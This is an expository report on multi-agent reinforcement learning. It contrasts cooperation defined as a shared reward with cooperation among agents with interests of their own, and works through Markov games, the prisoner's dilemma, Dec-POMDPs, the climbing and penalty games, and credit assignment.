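# Two meanings of cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning: one shared reward, or agents with interests of their own

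## Agents, rewards and games

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), a branch of machine learning, several programs learn by trial and error in one environment, where each program's actions affect the others' results. Much of the research concerns cooperation, a word that researchers use in two senses. Suppose that two robots harvest the same field. The farmer could credit each robot with the total crop, or only with what it picked itself. In either case, if the robots divide the rows sensibly and leave enough on the plants for regrowth, an onlooker would say that they cooperate.

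When the robots share one reward, neither can gain by making the other worse off, and the difficulty is working out who should go where. When each has its own reward, a robot that strips a plant bare keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the later loss, so it can score higher by picking more than is good for the pair.

Some researchers use "cooperation" both for agents that share one reward and for agents with interests of their own. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides the field into a team-based branch and a mixed-motive branch, and treats cooperation as the subject of both. Others use the word only when the reward is shared. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the cooperative kind as the one "in which all agents share a single, joint reward". This report covers the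 difference between the two meanings and the mistakes that come from switching between them without noticing.

### What a learning agent maximises

In this literature, an agent is the part of a system that receives observations and selects actions. In a harvesting robot, for example, the agent is the program that steers the robot, not the wheels or arm. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for selecting actions. For each state, it gives a probability for every available action. The policy can be a table in a small problem, but it is usually a neural network in a large one.

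A single reward is a poor guide, because an action now can change what is available later. The agent's target is therefore the return, the sum of its rewards over time. Most authors give later rewards less weight by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an apple the robot picks three steps from now counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73, of an apple picked now. Since chance affects both the environment and the choice of actions, the agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

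Reinforcement learning looks for that policy without a prior description of how the environment works. Q-learning, a long-established method, shows how this can be done. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Each step yields a reward r and a new state s′, and the agent moves its estimate a small fraction of the way towards

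r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the new state. After enough steps the estimates settle, at least for a lone agent in a small environment with suitable step sizes, and the agent can simply take whichever action has the highest estimate.

This update doesn't refer to other agents or to what the reward stands for. If r is the robot's own crop, the agent learns to raise its own crop, and if r is the total crop, it learns to raise the total. A "self-interested agent" is one that maximises its own reward, whatever that reward contains. The term doesn't imply selfishness, and it applies to all the robots in the example, including the pair that the farmer credits with the total.

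### Several agents in one game

The usual model of a single learner, the Markov decision process, treats everything outside the learner as an environment with fixed rules. A second agent can then appear only as one more piece of the scenery, as Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out. Littman's remedy was to bring in Markov games, also known as stochastic games, which game theorists had studied since the 1950s and which allow several agents to adapt at once. A Markov game consists of

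- a set of agents, numbered 1 to N;
- a set of states;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action (the actions of all the agents together);
- a reward function Rᵢ for each agent i, which gives that agent's reward for the step;
- a discount factor.

For the two robots, the state consists of each robot's position and the amount of fruit on every plant. The actions are moves and picks, and the transition function covers both picking and regrowth. The two arrangements differ only in the reward functions R₁ and R₂. In practice, each agent often sees only part of the state. If all the agents also share one reward function, the model is called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

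With a lone agent, "the best policy" is a well-defined phrase. With several it is incomplete, because an agent's expected return depends on the policies of its co-players, the other agents in the game. A best response fills the gap: it is a policy that gives agent i the highest expected return when the policies of all its co-players stay as they are. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the others. Write Vᵢ for agent i's expected return, πᵢ* for its equilibrium policy and π₋ᵢ* for the equilibrium policies of everyone else. The condition is that, from every state and for every alternative policy πᵢ,

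Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*).

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its return by changing only its own policy. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) note in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of the theory, that a discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions always has such an equilibrium, but may have more than one. For example, when two robots meet in a narrow row, both keeping left is one equilibrium and both keeping right is another. Most MARL algorithms aim to reach some equilibrium, which is hard because, while all the agents are learning, each one's improvement changes the problem the others face.

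Also, the definition depends only on whether any agent could do better by changing alone, not on whether all of them could do better by changing together.

### Identical, opposed and mixed rewards

Zhang and colleagues and Du and colleagues both sort Markov games into three classes by comparing the agents' reward functions.

In the first class, all agents have the same reward function, R₁ = R₂ = … = R_N. This is a shared reward, also called a team, common or joint reward. Every agent therefore ranks outcomes in the same order, and the joint policy with the highest return is best for all of them. That policy is also a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can raise the return further by changing its own policy. A fleet of warehouse robots under a single operator fits this class if the operator scores the fleet as a whole.

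When agents' interests are opposed, their rewards sum to zero at every step. In a two-player game such as chess, whatever one side gains the other loses, so the players have no reason to cooperate.

All other games fall into the general-sum class, whose formal definition places no restriction on the rewards. The general-sum games that matter here are mixed-motive games, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. People who fish from the same lake are in such a game, because they all need the stock to last but each would like a larger catch. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of a course on cooperation among AI systems, describes nearly all dealings between people as mixed-motive, including those within families and sports teams. That claim is broad but plausible, since perfect agreement is hard to find even among the members of a real team.

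Games in which all agents share one reward are usually called "fully cooperative". The word "cooperative" here describes the rewards, so two robots that share a reward are playing a fully cooperative game even if they collide all day and pick nothing. In a mixed-motive game, "cooperation" describes what the agents do or what results from it, and agents can fail to cooperate even when each plays well as measured by its own reward.

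### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard example of that last possibility is a game with one state, one simultaneous move and two actions, cooperate and defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give it these payoffs, with the row player's reward first in each cell:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
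| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

For the robots with separate credits, one can read "cooperate" as leaving enough fruit for the plants to recover and "defect" as stripping them.

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore the row player's best response either way, and because the table is symmetric, the same holds for the column player. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would have given each of them 3.

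A player who switches from cooperating to defecting raises its own reward by 1 and lowers the co-player's by 3, whatever the co-player does. The two rewards add up to 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one defects and 2 if both do. When both switch, each gains 1 from its own switch and loses 3 from the other's, so each ends up with 2 less than if both had cooperated.

Both players may know the whole table, reason without error and still defect. A promise to cooperate would not help unless something enforced it, because breaking it still gives a player 1 more than keeping it. Leibo and colleagues distinguish two motives for defecting, both present in this table: greed, since defecting against a cooperator gives 4 rather than 3, and fear, since defecting against a defector gives 1 rather than 0. They also studied sequential social dilemmas, which are longer games with the same tension, in which cooperation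 and defection are whole policies. Repetition and learning can change which choice gives the higher reward, but in a single round defecting does so whatever the other player does.

### The reward function as a design choice

Whoever builds a reinforcement learning system decides what reward each agent receives, whereas the payoffs in a human dilemma mostly come with the situation. The designer can therefore move the same physical task from one class of games to another by changing the rewards.

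An early experiment with neural-network agents used the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) gave each paddle its own Q-learning agent, with a neural network in place of the table of estimates. In the ordinary version, a player received +1 for putting the ball past the other and −1 for missing it, so the rewards were exactly opposed. In a second version, both players received −1 whenever the ball went out, no matter who missed it. The screen, the four available actions and the learning method stayed the same.

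The first pair learned to rally, to score and to put the ball back into play quickly. The second pair learned to keep the ball going for as long as possible. In some rallies, both paddles settled at the top edge of the screen and sent the ball straight across repeatedly. The second pair also learned to delay serving, because under their reward a new rally could bring only penalties. The shared reward had removed the conflict between the two agents, but maximizing it didn't require them to play Pong in the usual way.

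Tampuu and colleagues also varied the reward for scoring in steps between −1 and +1, while keeping the penalty for a miss at −1. At the intermediate values, a lost ball reduces the two players' combined reward, but each player does better if the other misses. Changing the scoring reward alone therefore gave the players mixed motives.

In Commons Harvest, a simulated field of fruit described in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain in a patch, and a patch that loses its last apple stays empty for good. The agent that picks an apple gets the whole reward, but all the agents share the harm from slower regrowth, so each bears a smaller part of the harm it causes as the number of agents grows. Willis and colleagues trained agents on their individual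 rewards and added players one at a time. The harvest held up in all five training runs with two to four agents, but it collapsed with five to seven, as the agents soon stripped the patches bare.

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents on an open-field version of this task, once with individual rewards and once with a common reward. Only the rewards changed; the algorithm and the rules for apple growth stayed the same. The average return was 67 with individual rewards and 420 with a common reward. Agents with individual rewards typically took the last apple in a patch. Across the three layouts tested, by the paper's measure, fewer than two apples remained on the map under individual rewards, compared with more than seventeen under a common reward.

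A party that builds and rewards all the agents can try to resolve a social dilemma by rewarding each agent with the total. But if one of the two robots belongs to the farmer and the other to a neighbour, neither owner can set both reward functions, and each has the same reason as a player in the prisoner's dilemma to leave their own robot's reward as it is.

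## Cooperation as one shared reward

### How the word came to mean a shared reward

Early work on multi-agent learning used "cooperative" for agents that exchange information. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents*, Tan (1993) trained simulated hunters to catch randomly moving prey on a grid. Tan called hunters "cooperative" if they shared their sensations (what each currently saw), their episodes (records of a whole successful hunt) or their learned policies, and "independent" if they ignored each other. The definition did not depend on their rewards. In the tasks where one hunter could catch the prey alone, only that hunter received the reward, so a hunter that reported the prey's position was helping a rival. In other tasks a catch took both hunters, and the two always received equal rewards. By today's definition, any such pair is cooperative, even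 if the hunters ignore each other.

In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996), Craig Boutilier called agents cooperative if they have the same utility function. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, likewise called a decision problem cooperative because "each agent's reward is drawn from the same distribution". This definition does not require communication. Some of the learners in the 1998 experiments took no account of other agents.

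Panait and Luke (2005), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, thought a joint reward was too narrow a test of cooperation for the literature they were surveying. They were concerned with credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent's actions produced a reward. A designer who wants a good team may reward each agent for its own contribution, and the rewards are then no longer equal. Panait and Luke therefore went by the experimenter's intent, and called a system cooperative if its design is meant to encourage cooperation among the agents, "even if in the end they fail to do so". Two harvesting robots credited with their own crops would be cooperative under this definition if the farmer meant them to work as a team. The definition matches the way engineers talk about their projects, but nobody could apply it by inspecting the game alone, because two systems with identical states,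 actions and rewards could get different labels if their builders had different intentions.

Formal work mostly kept the stricter test. Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter (2008), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a game fully cooperative if all reward functions are equal. Amato's introduction, revised in September 2026, applies the same test to the whole field of cooperative MARL. Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also treat a common team reward as the cooperative setting. Some work still uses the broader meaning, including the survey by Du and colleagues.

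### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model of cooperative MARL is the Dec-POMDP. In Amato's version, it consists of

- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a finite set of states, with a probability distribution b₀ over the starting state;
- a finite set of actions for each agent, so that a joint action **a** contains one action per agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state s′ after joint action **a** in state s;
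- one reward function R(s, **a**), whose value every agent receives;
- a finite set of observations for each agent;
- an observation function, which gives the probability of each joint observation **o** (one observation per agent) when **a** has led to s′;
- a horizon H, the number of steps until the end, or a discount factor γ, or both.

For the harvesting robots, the state is the whole field and an observation might be the few plants within range of one robot's camera. A single observation seldom shows the whole state, so an agent usually does better with memory. Agent i's local history hᵢ is the sequence of its past actions and observations. Its local policy πᵢ selects an action using only hᵢ, and the joint policy π is the collection of all the local policies.

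Write **h** for the local histories of all the agents together. The value of a deterministic joint policy is then

V^π(**h**) = Σₛ P(s | **h**, b₀) [ R(s, **a**) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, **a**) Σₒ P(**o** | **a**, s′) V^π(**hao**) ], where **a** = π(**h**).

The first sum averages over the states the team may be in, given everything its members have done and seen. For each state, the bracket adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the longer history **hao**, which is **h** followed by the new joint action and joint observation. With a finite horizon, the value is zero after the last step. The value of the empty history, V^π(**h**₀), is the expected return from the start, and an optimal joint policy maximizes it.

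No agent can do this calculation from its own experience while acting, because no agent sees **h**. Restricting each agent to its local history also makes the model decentralized. If every agent could act on **h**, the team would face an ordinary single-agent problem with a large action set.

A Markov game in which each agent has its own observations is called a partially observable stochastic game. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) defines it by a list like the one above, except that each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ. Setting R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ = R turns the game into a Dec-POMDP and leaves every other element the same. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) notes that in a simulator this takes one line of code, which returns the same number to every agent. The change alters what counts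 as a solution, because game theorists look for equilibria of the general model, whereas a Dec-POMDP has a best joint policy.

### One player against nature

Boutilier's 1996 paper contains an argument for treating such a team as a single agent. Its steps are these:

1. All the agents have the same utility function, so they rank every possible outcome in the same order.
2. The joint policy at the top of that ranking is best for each agent, and no agent has a reason to hold out for a different one.
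3. A single decision-maker with the same utility function, choosing everyone's actions at once, would select that joint policy too.
4. One can therefore view the group as one player whose only opponent is chance, or "nature" in the language of game theory.

If cooperating agents have equal utilities, much of game theory becomes unnecessary. Theories of negotiation deal with how players divide a gain, and theories of coalitions deal with which subgroups would do better on their own. Agents with equal utilities have nothing to divide, and a subgroup can't gain anything the others don't also gain.

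In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, if both players receive the sum of the two payoffs, switching from defection to cooperation adds 2 to a player's reward whatever the co-player does. A single player choosing both moves would pick mutual cooperation, which is worth 6.

The argument works best in the multiagent Markov decision process (MMDP), a model from the same paper. In an MMDP, all agents share a reward and see the full state. Amato explains that any single-agent method can solve an MMDP if it treats the joint action as one action. Each agent then carries out its own part of the resulting policy. The number of joint actions can still make this difficult. Ten agents with four actions each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint actions in every state.

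Even in an MMDP, equal utilities don't quite turn a group into one player, because several joint actions may tie for best. In one game that Claus and Boutilier studied, two agents each choose between two actions, and both receive 10 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. A single player could take either matching pair, but two agents planning separately will each find both pairs equally good, and may aim for different ones and get 0. More generally, Garrido-Merchán notes that the one-player view preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which of the best joint actions each agent will select. A convention breaks the tie, but it has to come from outside the reward function.

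Claus and Boutilier found that agents that share a reward but learn separately can settle on an equilibrium that isn't the best one.

### What private observations cost

Members of a team also may not know what their teammates have seen, while a single player knows everything it has seen. Garrido-Merchán uses a small example to measure how much a team loses because of this. Someone is trapped in one of two rooms, each equally likely. Each of two rescuers gets a private hint that points to the victim's door four times out of five, then picks a door without consulting the other. Both score 10 if they both enter the victim's room, −10 if they both enter the empty room, and a penalty p if they split up.

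A planner that saw both signals would send the pair to the door the signals favoured, or to either door if the signals disagreed. Both signals are correct with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. When they disagree, the pair is as likely to be right as wrong and scores 0 on average. The planner's expected score is therefore 6.4 − 0.4 = 6.

If each rescuer follows its own signal, the pair splits up whenever the signals disagree, which happens with probability 0.32. The expected score is 6 + 0.32p. With p = −2 this is 5.36, close to the planner's result. With p = −20 it is −0.4, so the rescuers do better to ignore their signals and always enter the same agreed door, for an expected score of 0. This becomes the better choice when p falls below −18.75. The signals are equally accurate in all these cases and the rescuers have the same goal, yet at p = −20 they score 6 points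 less than they would with a shared view.

A version of the one-player argument still holds when agents have private information. It uses an imagined coordinator that sees only what all the agents know in common. Good actions depend on private information, so instead of choosing actions, the coordinator gives each agent a rule that maps what the agent may see to what it should do. Garrido-Merchán sets out a theorem by Nayyar and colleagues that the coordinator's single-agent problem has the same best value as the original team problem. For the rescuers, the coordinator chooses among four rules per agent: always left, always right, follow the signal or do the opposite. That makes 16 pairs of rules, few enough to check by hand. With three agents, eight possible private observations and four actions, there are 65,536 rules per agent and about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations for a single step.

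Boutilier's conclusion about negotiation and coalitions holds with or without private observations, since it depends only on the agents wanting the same thing. But equal utilities don't ensure that the agents see the same things or make the same choice among equally good options. Panait and Luke include limited knowledge in their definition of a multi-agent environment, arguing that without such limits the agents could behave like "mere appendages of a single master controller".

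### How hard it is to find the best joint policy

The number of joint policies grows very fast with the horizon. Take two agents with two actions and two observations each. At the first step, an agent has observed nothing, so its policy needs one entry. There are two possible histories after one observation and four after two. At horizon 3, a deterministic policy therefore has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 entries with two options for each, which makes 2⁷ = 128 policies. Any policy of one agent can go with any policy of the other, so there are 128² = 16,384 joint policies. In general, an agent with |A| actions and |O| observations has

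|A| to the power (|O|^H − 1) / (|O| − 1)

deterministic policies at horizon H.

| Horizon | Entries in one agent's policy | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

These figures exclude an agent's own past actions from its history, because a deterministic policy already determines them. Some authors include them. For example, the formula in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) gives 21 entries and about two million policies per agent at horizon 3.

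Bernstein and colleagues encountered this growth in a problem the same size as the one in the table. Two nodes of a network share a channel that carries one message at a time, and both receive a reward of 1 whenever a message gets through. On a machine with two gigabytes of memory, a program that kept every policy completed horizon 3, then ran out of memory. Their method discards any policy that the agent could replace without loss, whatever the state and the co-player's plan. It completed horizon 4 with about 1% of the policies that the exhaustive program would have needed to store. The best pair of policies earned 3.89 out of a possible 4 when both nodes started with a message to send.

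The problem has only five states. If both nodes could see the state, a planner could work backwards from the last step and evaluate four joint actions in each state at each of four steps, 80 values in all. If each node sees only its own observations, there are more than a billion possible joint policies over the same four steps.

Complexity theory makes the comparison general by classifying problems by how the work of solving them grows with the length of their description. Here the problem is to decide whether some policy achieves an expected total reward of at least K. For one agent that sees the state, this is P-complete, so an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. For one agent with a partial view, it is PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory is enough, but the known exact algorithms take exponential time. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013; first published in 2000) proved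 in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. For problems in NEXP, a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, but finding one probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. P and NEXP are known to differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs can exist.

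Their proof also shows that all the extra difficulty comes from what each agent can't see, since the agents' interests always coincide. It starts from the problem of whether square tiles of given types can fill a huge grid so that all neighbours match. In the corresponding Dec-POMDP, each agent sees one randomly chosen position on the grid and names a tile for it. Both agents then receive −1 if they name different tiles for the same position, mismatched tiles for adjacent positions, or a wrong tile for the corner, and 0 otherwise. Neither knows which position the other has seen, so they can be sure of 0 only if both follow the same complete and correct tiling. An agent that saw both positions would only need to name two tiles that pass the check.

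Some teams have an easier task. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) covers agents that together observe the full state and don't affect one another's transitions or observations. Their problem is NP-complete, and it becomes P-complete if they also share a single goal state and every action carries the same penalty. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) sorts agents into a fixed number of groups and counts how many in each group follow a given policy. For a fixed horizon, the number of joint policies to consider grows only polynomially with the number of agents.

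The NEXP result concerns exact solutions in the worst case, and practical methods usually accept approximate ones. In *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), agents with limited memory perform about as well as the best existing methods on standard test problems. How much agents need to remember may therefore be a better guide to a problem's difficulty than the problem's size.

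### When the rewards differ

With a shared reward, V^π(**h**₀) is a single number, so it can be used to compare any two joint policies. If each agent has its own reward function, the same formula gives a list of values, V₁ to Vₙ, one per agent, and "the highest value" is undefined without a rule for comparing lists.

Some joint policies can be compared without such a decision. One joint policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the possible payoffs are (3, 3), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), and only (1, 1) is dominated. Choosing among the other three requires a further rule. Maximizing the sum gives (3, 3), as does maximizing the lower of the two payoffs. But a weighted sum, with weight w on the row player's payoff and 1 − w on the column player's, is highest at (4, 0) when w exceeds 3/4.

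Even the plain sum depends on the units chosen for each agent's reward. Suppose the row player's payoffs are all ten times larger. Its best responses stay the same, because they depend only on comparisons among its own payoffs. But the sum is now 33 for mutual cooperation and 40 when the row player defects against a cooperator, so a different joint policy maximizes the sum. Researchers who study mixed-motive games often report the collective return, which is the sum or average of all the agents' accumulated rewards. This measure is useful, but it counts one unit of reward the same for every agent.

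An equilibrium avoids comparisons between agents and is the usual replacement for an optimum in general-sum games, but it can be a poor outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium, (1, 1), is also the only Pareto-dominated outcome. With a shared reward, the joint policy with the highest value is both an equilibrium and undominated, so this conflict does not arise. When there are several equilibria, agents with a shared reward also agree on which is best, while agents with different rewards may disagree. Buşoniu and colleagues put the difficulty of defining a good learning goal first among the challenges of MARL. The goals they found in the literature centre on whether learning settles down and whether each agent adapts to the others, but neither guarantees a good result for the group.

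A shared reward clearly simplifies the computation when every agent sees the state. According to Garrido-Merchán's summary, one can then find the best joint policy in time polynomial in the number of states and joint actions. With unrestricted rewards, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that class. The difference is harder to see under partial observability, because Dec-POMDPs are so hard even with a shared reward.

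A team with a shared reward can also face a choice of weights if it has several objectives, such as speed and safety. In the model that Xia and Herrmann use, every agent receives the same list of rewards, one for each objective. Until someone sets weights for the objectives, the solution is only a set of undominated joint policies. The mathematics is the same as for agents with different rewards, but a designer can set a team's weights without making any member worse off relative to another, because they all receive the same rewards. If the rewards belong to agents with different owners, the weights determine who gets what, and the owners have to negotiate the weights.

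## What stays hard when the reward is shared

Agents that share a reward have no conflicting interests, but they can still earn much less than the best joint policy would give them. Finding that policy is hard even when every transition and reward is known, and learners start without that knowledge. They learn the value of their actions by trying them while the other agents do the same.

### The climbing game

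Claus and Boutilier showed how this can go wrong in two games so small that anyone can find the best outcome by looking at the table. Each game has one state, two agents and three actions, and the agents play it many times. In the climbing game, both agents receive the number in the cell:

| | Column agent: A | Column agent: B | Column agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
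| **Row agent: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row agent: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best joint action is (A, A). Learners that start without the table usually end up at (B, B), because of what each action earns on average while the co-player is still exploring. An "independent learner", in Claus and Boutilier's terms, applies ordinary Q-learning to its own actions and ignores the co-player's. If the co-player tries all three actions equally often, the learner's estimates approach these averages:

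| Action | Row agent | Column agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33 | (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33 |
| B | (−30 + 7 + 0) / 3 = −7.67 | (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.67 |
| C | (0 + 6 + 5) / 3 = 3.67 | (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.67 |

So both agents first settle on C. Claus and Boutilier then observed a climb in steps:

1. At (C, C) each agent receives 5. The column agent still explores now and then, finds that B earns 6 against C, and switches.
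2. The row agent now faces B. Against B, its own B earns 7 and C earns 6, so it switches too.
3. At (B, B) each receives 7. An agent that tries A alone gets −30, and neither agent gains by trying C.

The remaining step, from 7 to 11, requires both agents to change together. Suppose the column agent plays A with probability p and B otherwise. The row agent then averages 41p − 30 by playing A and 6 − 6p by playing C, so A is better only if p is above 36/47, or about 0.77. The column agent has a similar threshold, about 0.73. Neither agent will play A that often unless the other also plays A. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this pattern "relative overgeneralisation", in which a worse equilibrium attracts learners because its actions do better against an arbitrary co-player.

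(B, B) resembles mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, since both agents would be better off with a different outcome but neither can gain by changing its action alone. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the better outcome in the climbing game, (A, A), is also an equilibrium, so if the agents could agree to play A, neither would have a reason to break the agreement.

Learning the payoffs doesn't guarantee that agents will settle on the best joint action. Claus and Boutilier also studied "joint action learners", which see the co-player's actions and keep a separate estimate for each of the nine cells. Such an agent can learn that (A, A) is worth 11, but when it chooses an action, it weights the cells by how often the co-player has played each action, which gives nearly the same averages as before. Claus and Boutilier proved that, if exploration fades in a suitable way, both kinds of learner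 almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

### The penalty game

Their other game has two equally good outcomes and a penalty k, zero or negative, for mixing them up:

| | Column agent: A | Column agent: B | Column agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent: A** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Row agent: B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Row agent: C** | k | 0 | 10 |

Against a co-player that explores at random, A and C each average (10 + k)/3, where k is the penalty, and B averages 2/3. B therefore looks best once k falls below −8. At k = −100, A and C average −30 and B averages 0.67. Claus and Boutilier averaged over 100 trials and found that agents became less likely to reach either of the best outcomes as the penalty grew. At k = −100, they were almost certain to settle on (B, B), which is worth 2.

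The problem remains when agents use neural networks. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) ran nine algorithms on both games, with 25 rounds per episode. In the penalty game, all nine earned about 250 (10 per round) with no penalty and about 50 (2 per round) at k = −25. Larger penalties made no further difference. In the climbing game, where the best possible return is 275, most averaged about 175 (7 per round). Independent Q-learning averaged 195 over five runs, so at least one run earned more than the 175 that (B, B) yields.

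The outcome also depends on how agents explore and how they respond to bad results. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, measured how often several variants of Q-learning found the best joint action:

| Method | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing game, partly random payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 97% | 16% | not tested |
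| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary Q-learning reached 97% only with a carefully tuned exploration schedule, and changing one setting could turn success into failure. The other methods are optimistic. Distributed Q-learning raises an agent's estimate after a good result and ignores bad ones, assuming that penalties come from the co-player's exploration. This fails when payoffs are random, because lucky draws push the estimates too high. Hysteretic Q-learning also lowers its estimates, but more slowly than it raises them. Recursive FMQ uses how often an action has earned its highest reward. When every payoff was random, it found the best joint action in 58% of trials, while hysteretic Q-learning found it in none.

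Optimism has since worked with neural networks too. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), agents trained with an optimistic update reached the best outcome of the climbing game, while agents trained with the same method without that update reached a worse one.

This optimism is reasonable when the reward is shared, because a co-player rewarded for the same outcome can be expected to do its part eventually. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player has its own reward, an optimistic learner would value defection at 4, the reward for defecting against a cooperator, and ignore the 1 it received each time both players defected.

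### Credit assignment

In larger teams, an agent may not be able to tell whether its own action increased the shared reward. Suppose that ten robots are each rewarded with the team's total crop, and that each of the other nine picks an apple with probability 1/2 at every step. One robot's apple raises the total by 1, but the others' combined contribution varies with a standard deviation of 1.5. The robot must pick 36 times to estimate its average reward for picking with a standard error of 0.25. In a team of a hundred, it must pick 396 times. A robot rewarded only for its own crop can see the apple's value after picking once.

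Exploration adds to the noise. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one of them explores is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, as Matignon and colleagues point out. With ten agents that each explore 10% of the time, at least one explores on about 65% of steps.

Rewarding each agent for its own work would make the signal clearer, but it can bring back conflict. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) includes an example, a task called Checkers. The first player adds 10 to the team's reward for each apple it eats and subtracts 10 for each lemon. For the second player, the amounts are 1 and −1. A wall of lemons blocks the way to the apples, so the team does best if the second player eats lemons to clear a path and leaves the apples to the first. Under separate rewards, the second player would lose 1 for each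 lemon it ate and gain nothing from the apples its teammate ate.

A "difference reward" can give individual feedback without this conflict. It is the team's reward minus what the team would have received if agent i had taken some default action cᵢ:

Dᵢ = R(s, **a**) − R(s, (cᵢ, **a**₋ᵢ)),

where **a**₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. Agent i can't affect the subtracted term, so anything it does to raise Dᵢ also raises the team's reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, take the sum of the payoffs as the team's reward and defection as the default. A player that cooperates gets 6 − 4 = 2 if the co-player cooperates and 4 − 2 = 2 if it defects. A player that defects gets 0 either way. The two players' rewards can then differ, yet their interests still agree. The difficulty, according to Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, is that the method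 usually needs a simulator to work out what would have happened, and a sensible default action can be hard to choose.

### Lazy agents and free riders

Poor credit assignment can leave one agent working and another idle. Sunehag and colleagues call the idle one a "lazy agent". They found the problem even when a single central learner controlled both agents. If one agent learns something useful first, the second agent's clumsy exploration interferes with it and lowers the team's reward, which discourages the second agent from learning. In their example, two footballers share a reward for goals. The weaker player's shots turn out worse on average, so that player learns not to shoot.

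Suppose one harvesting robot picks 10 apples a day. An untrained second robot picks 1 on the days it tries, but it blocks the narrow rows, so the first robot picks 3 fewer. The shared reward is 8 when the second robot tries and 10 when it stays parked, so the second robot learns to stay parked. With practice, it could have picked 6 apples without getting in the way, and the shared reward would have been 16.

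A free rider may look just like the lazy robot, but it is idle because idleness earns it more. The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as a game in which two agents start with 1 each and each may pay 1 to give the other 3. A free rider that keeps its money ends up 1 better off than if it had paid, and its co-player ends up 3 worse off. The lazy robot's idleness leaves both robots with 6 less than they would have earned after it had practised.

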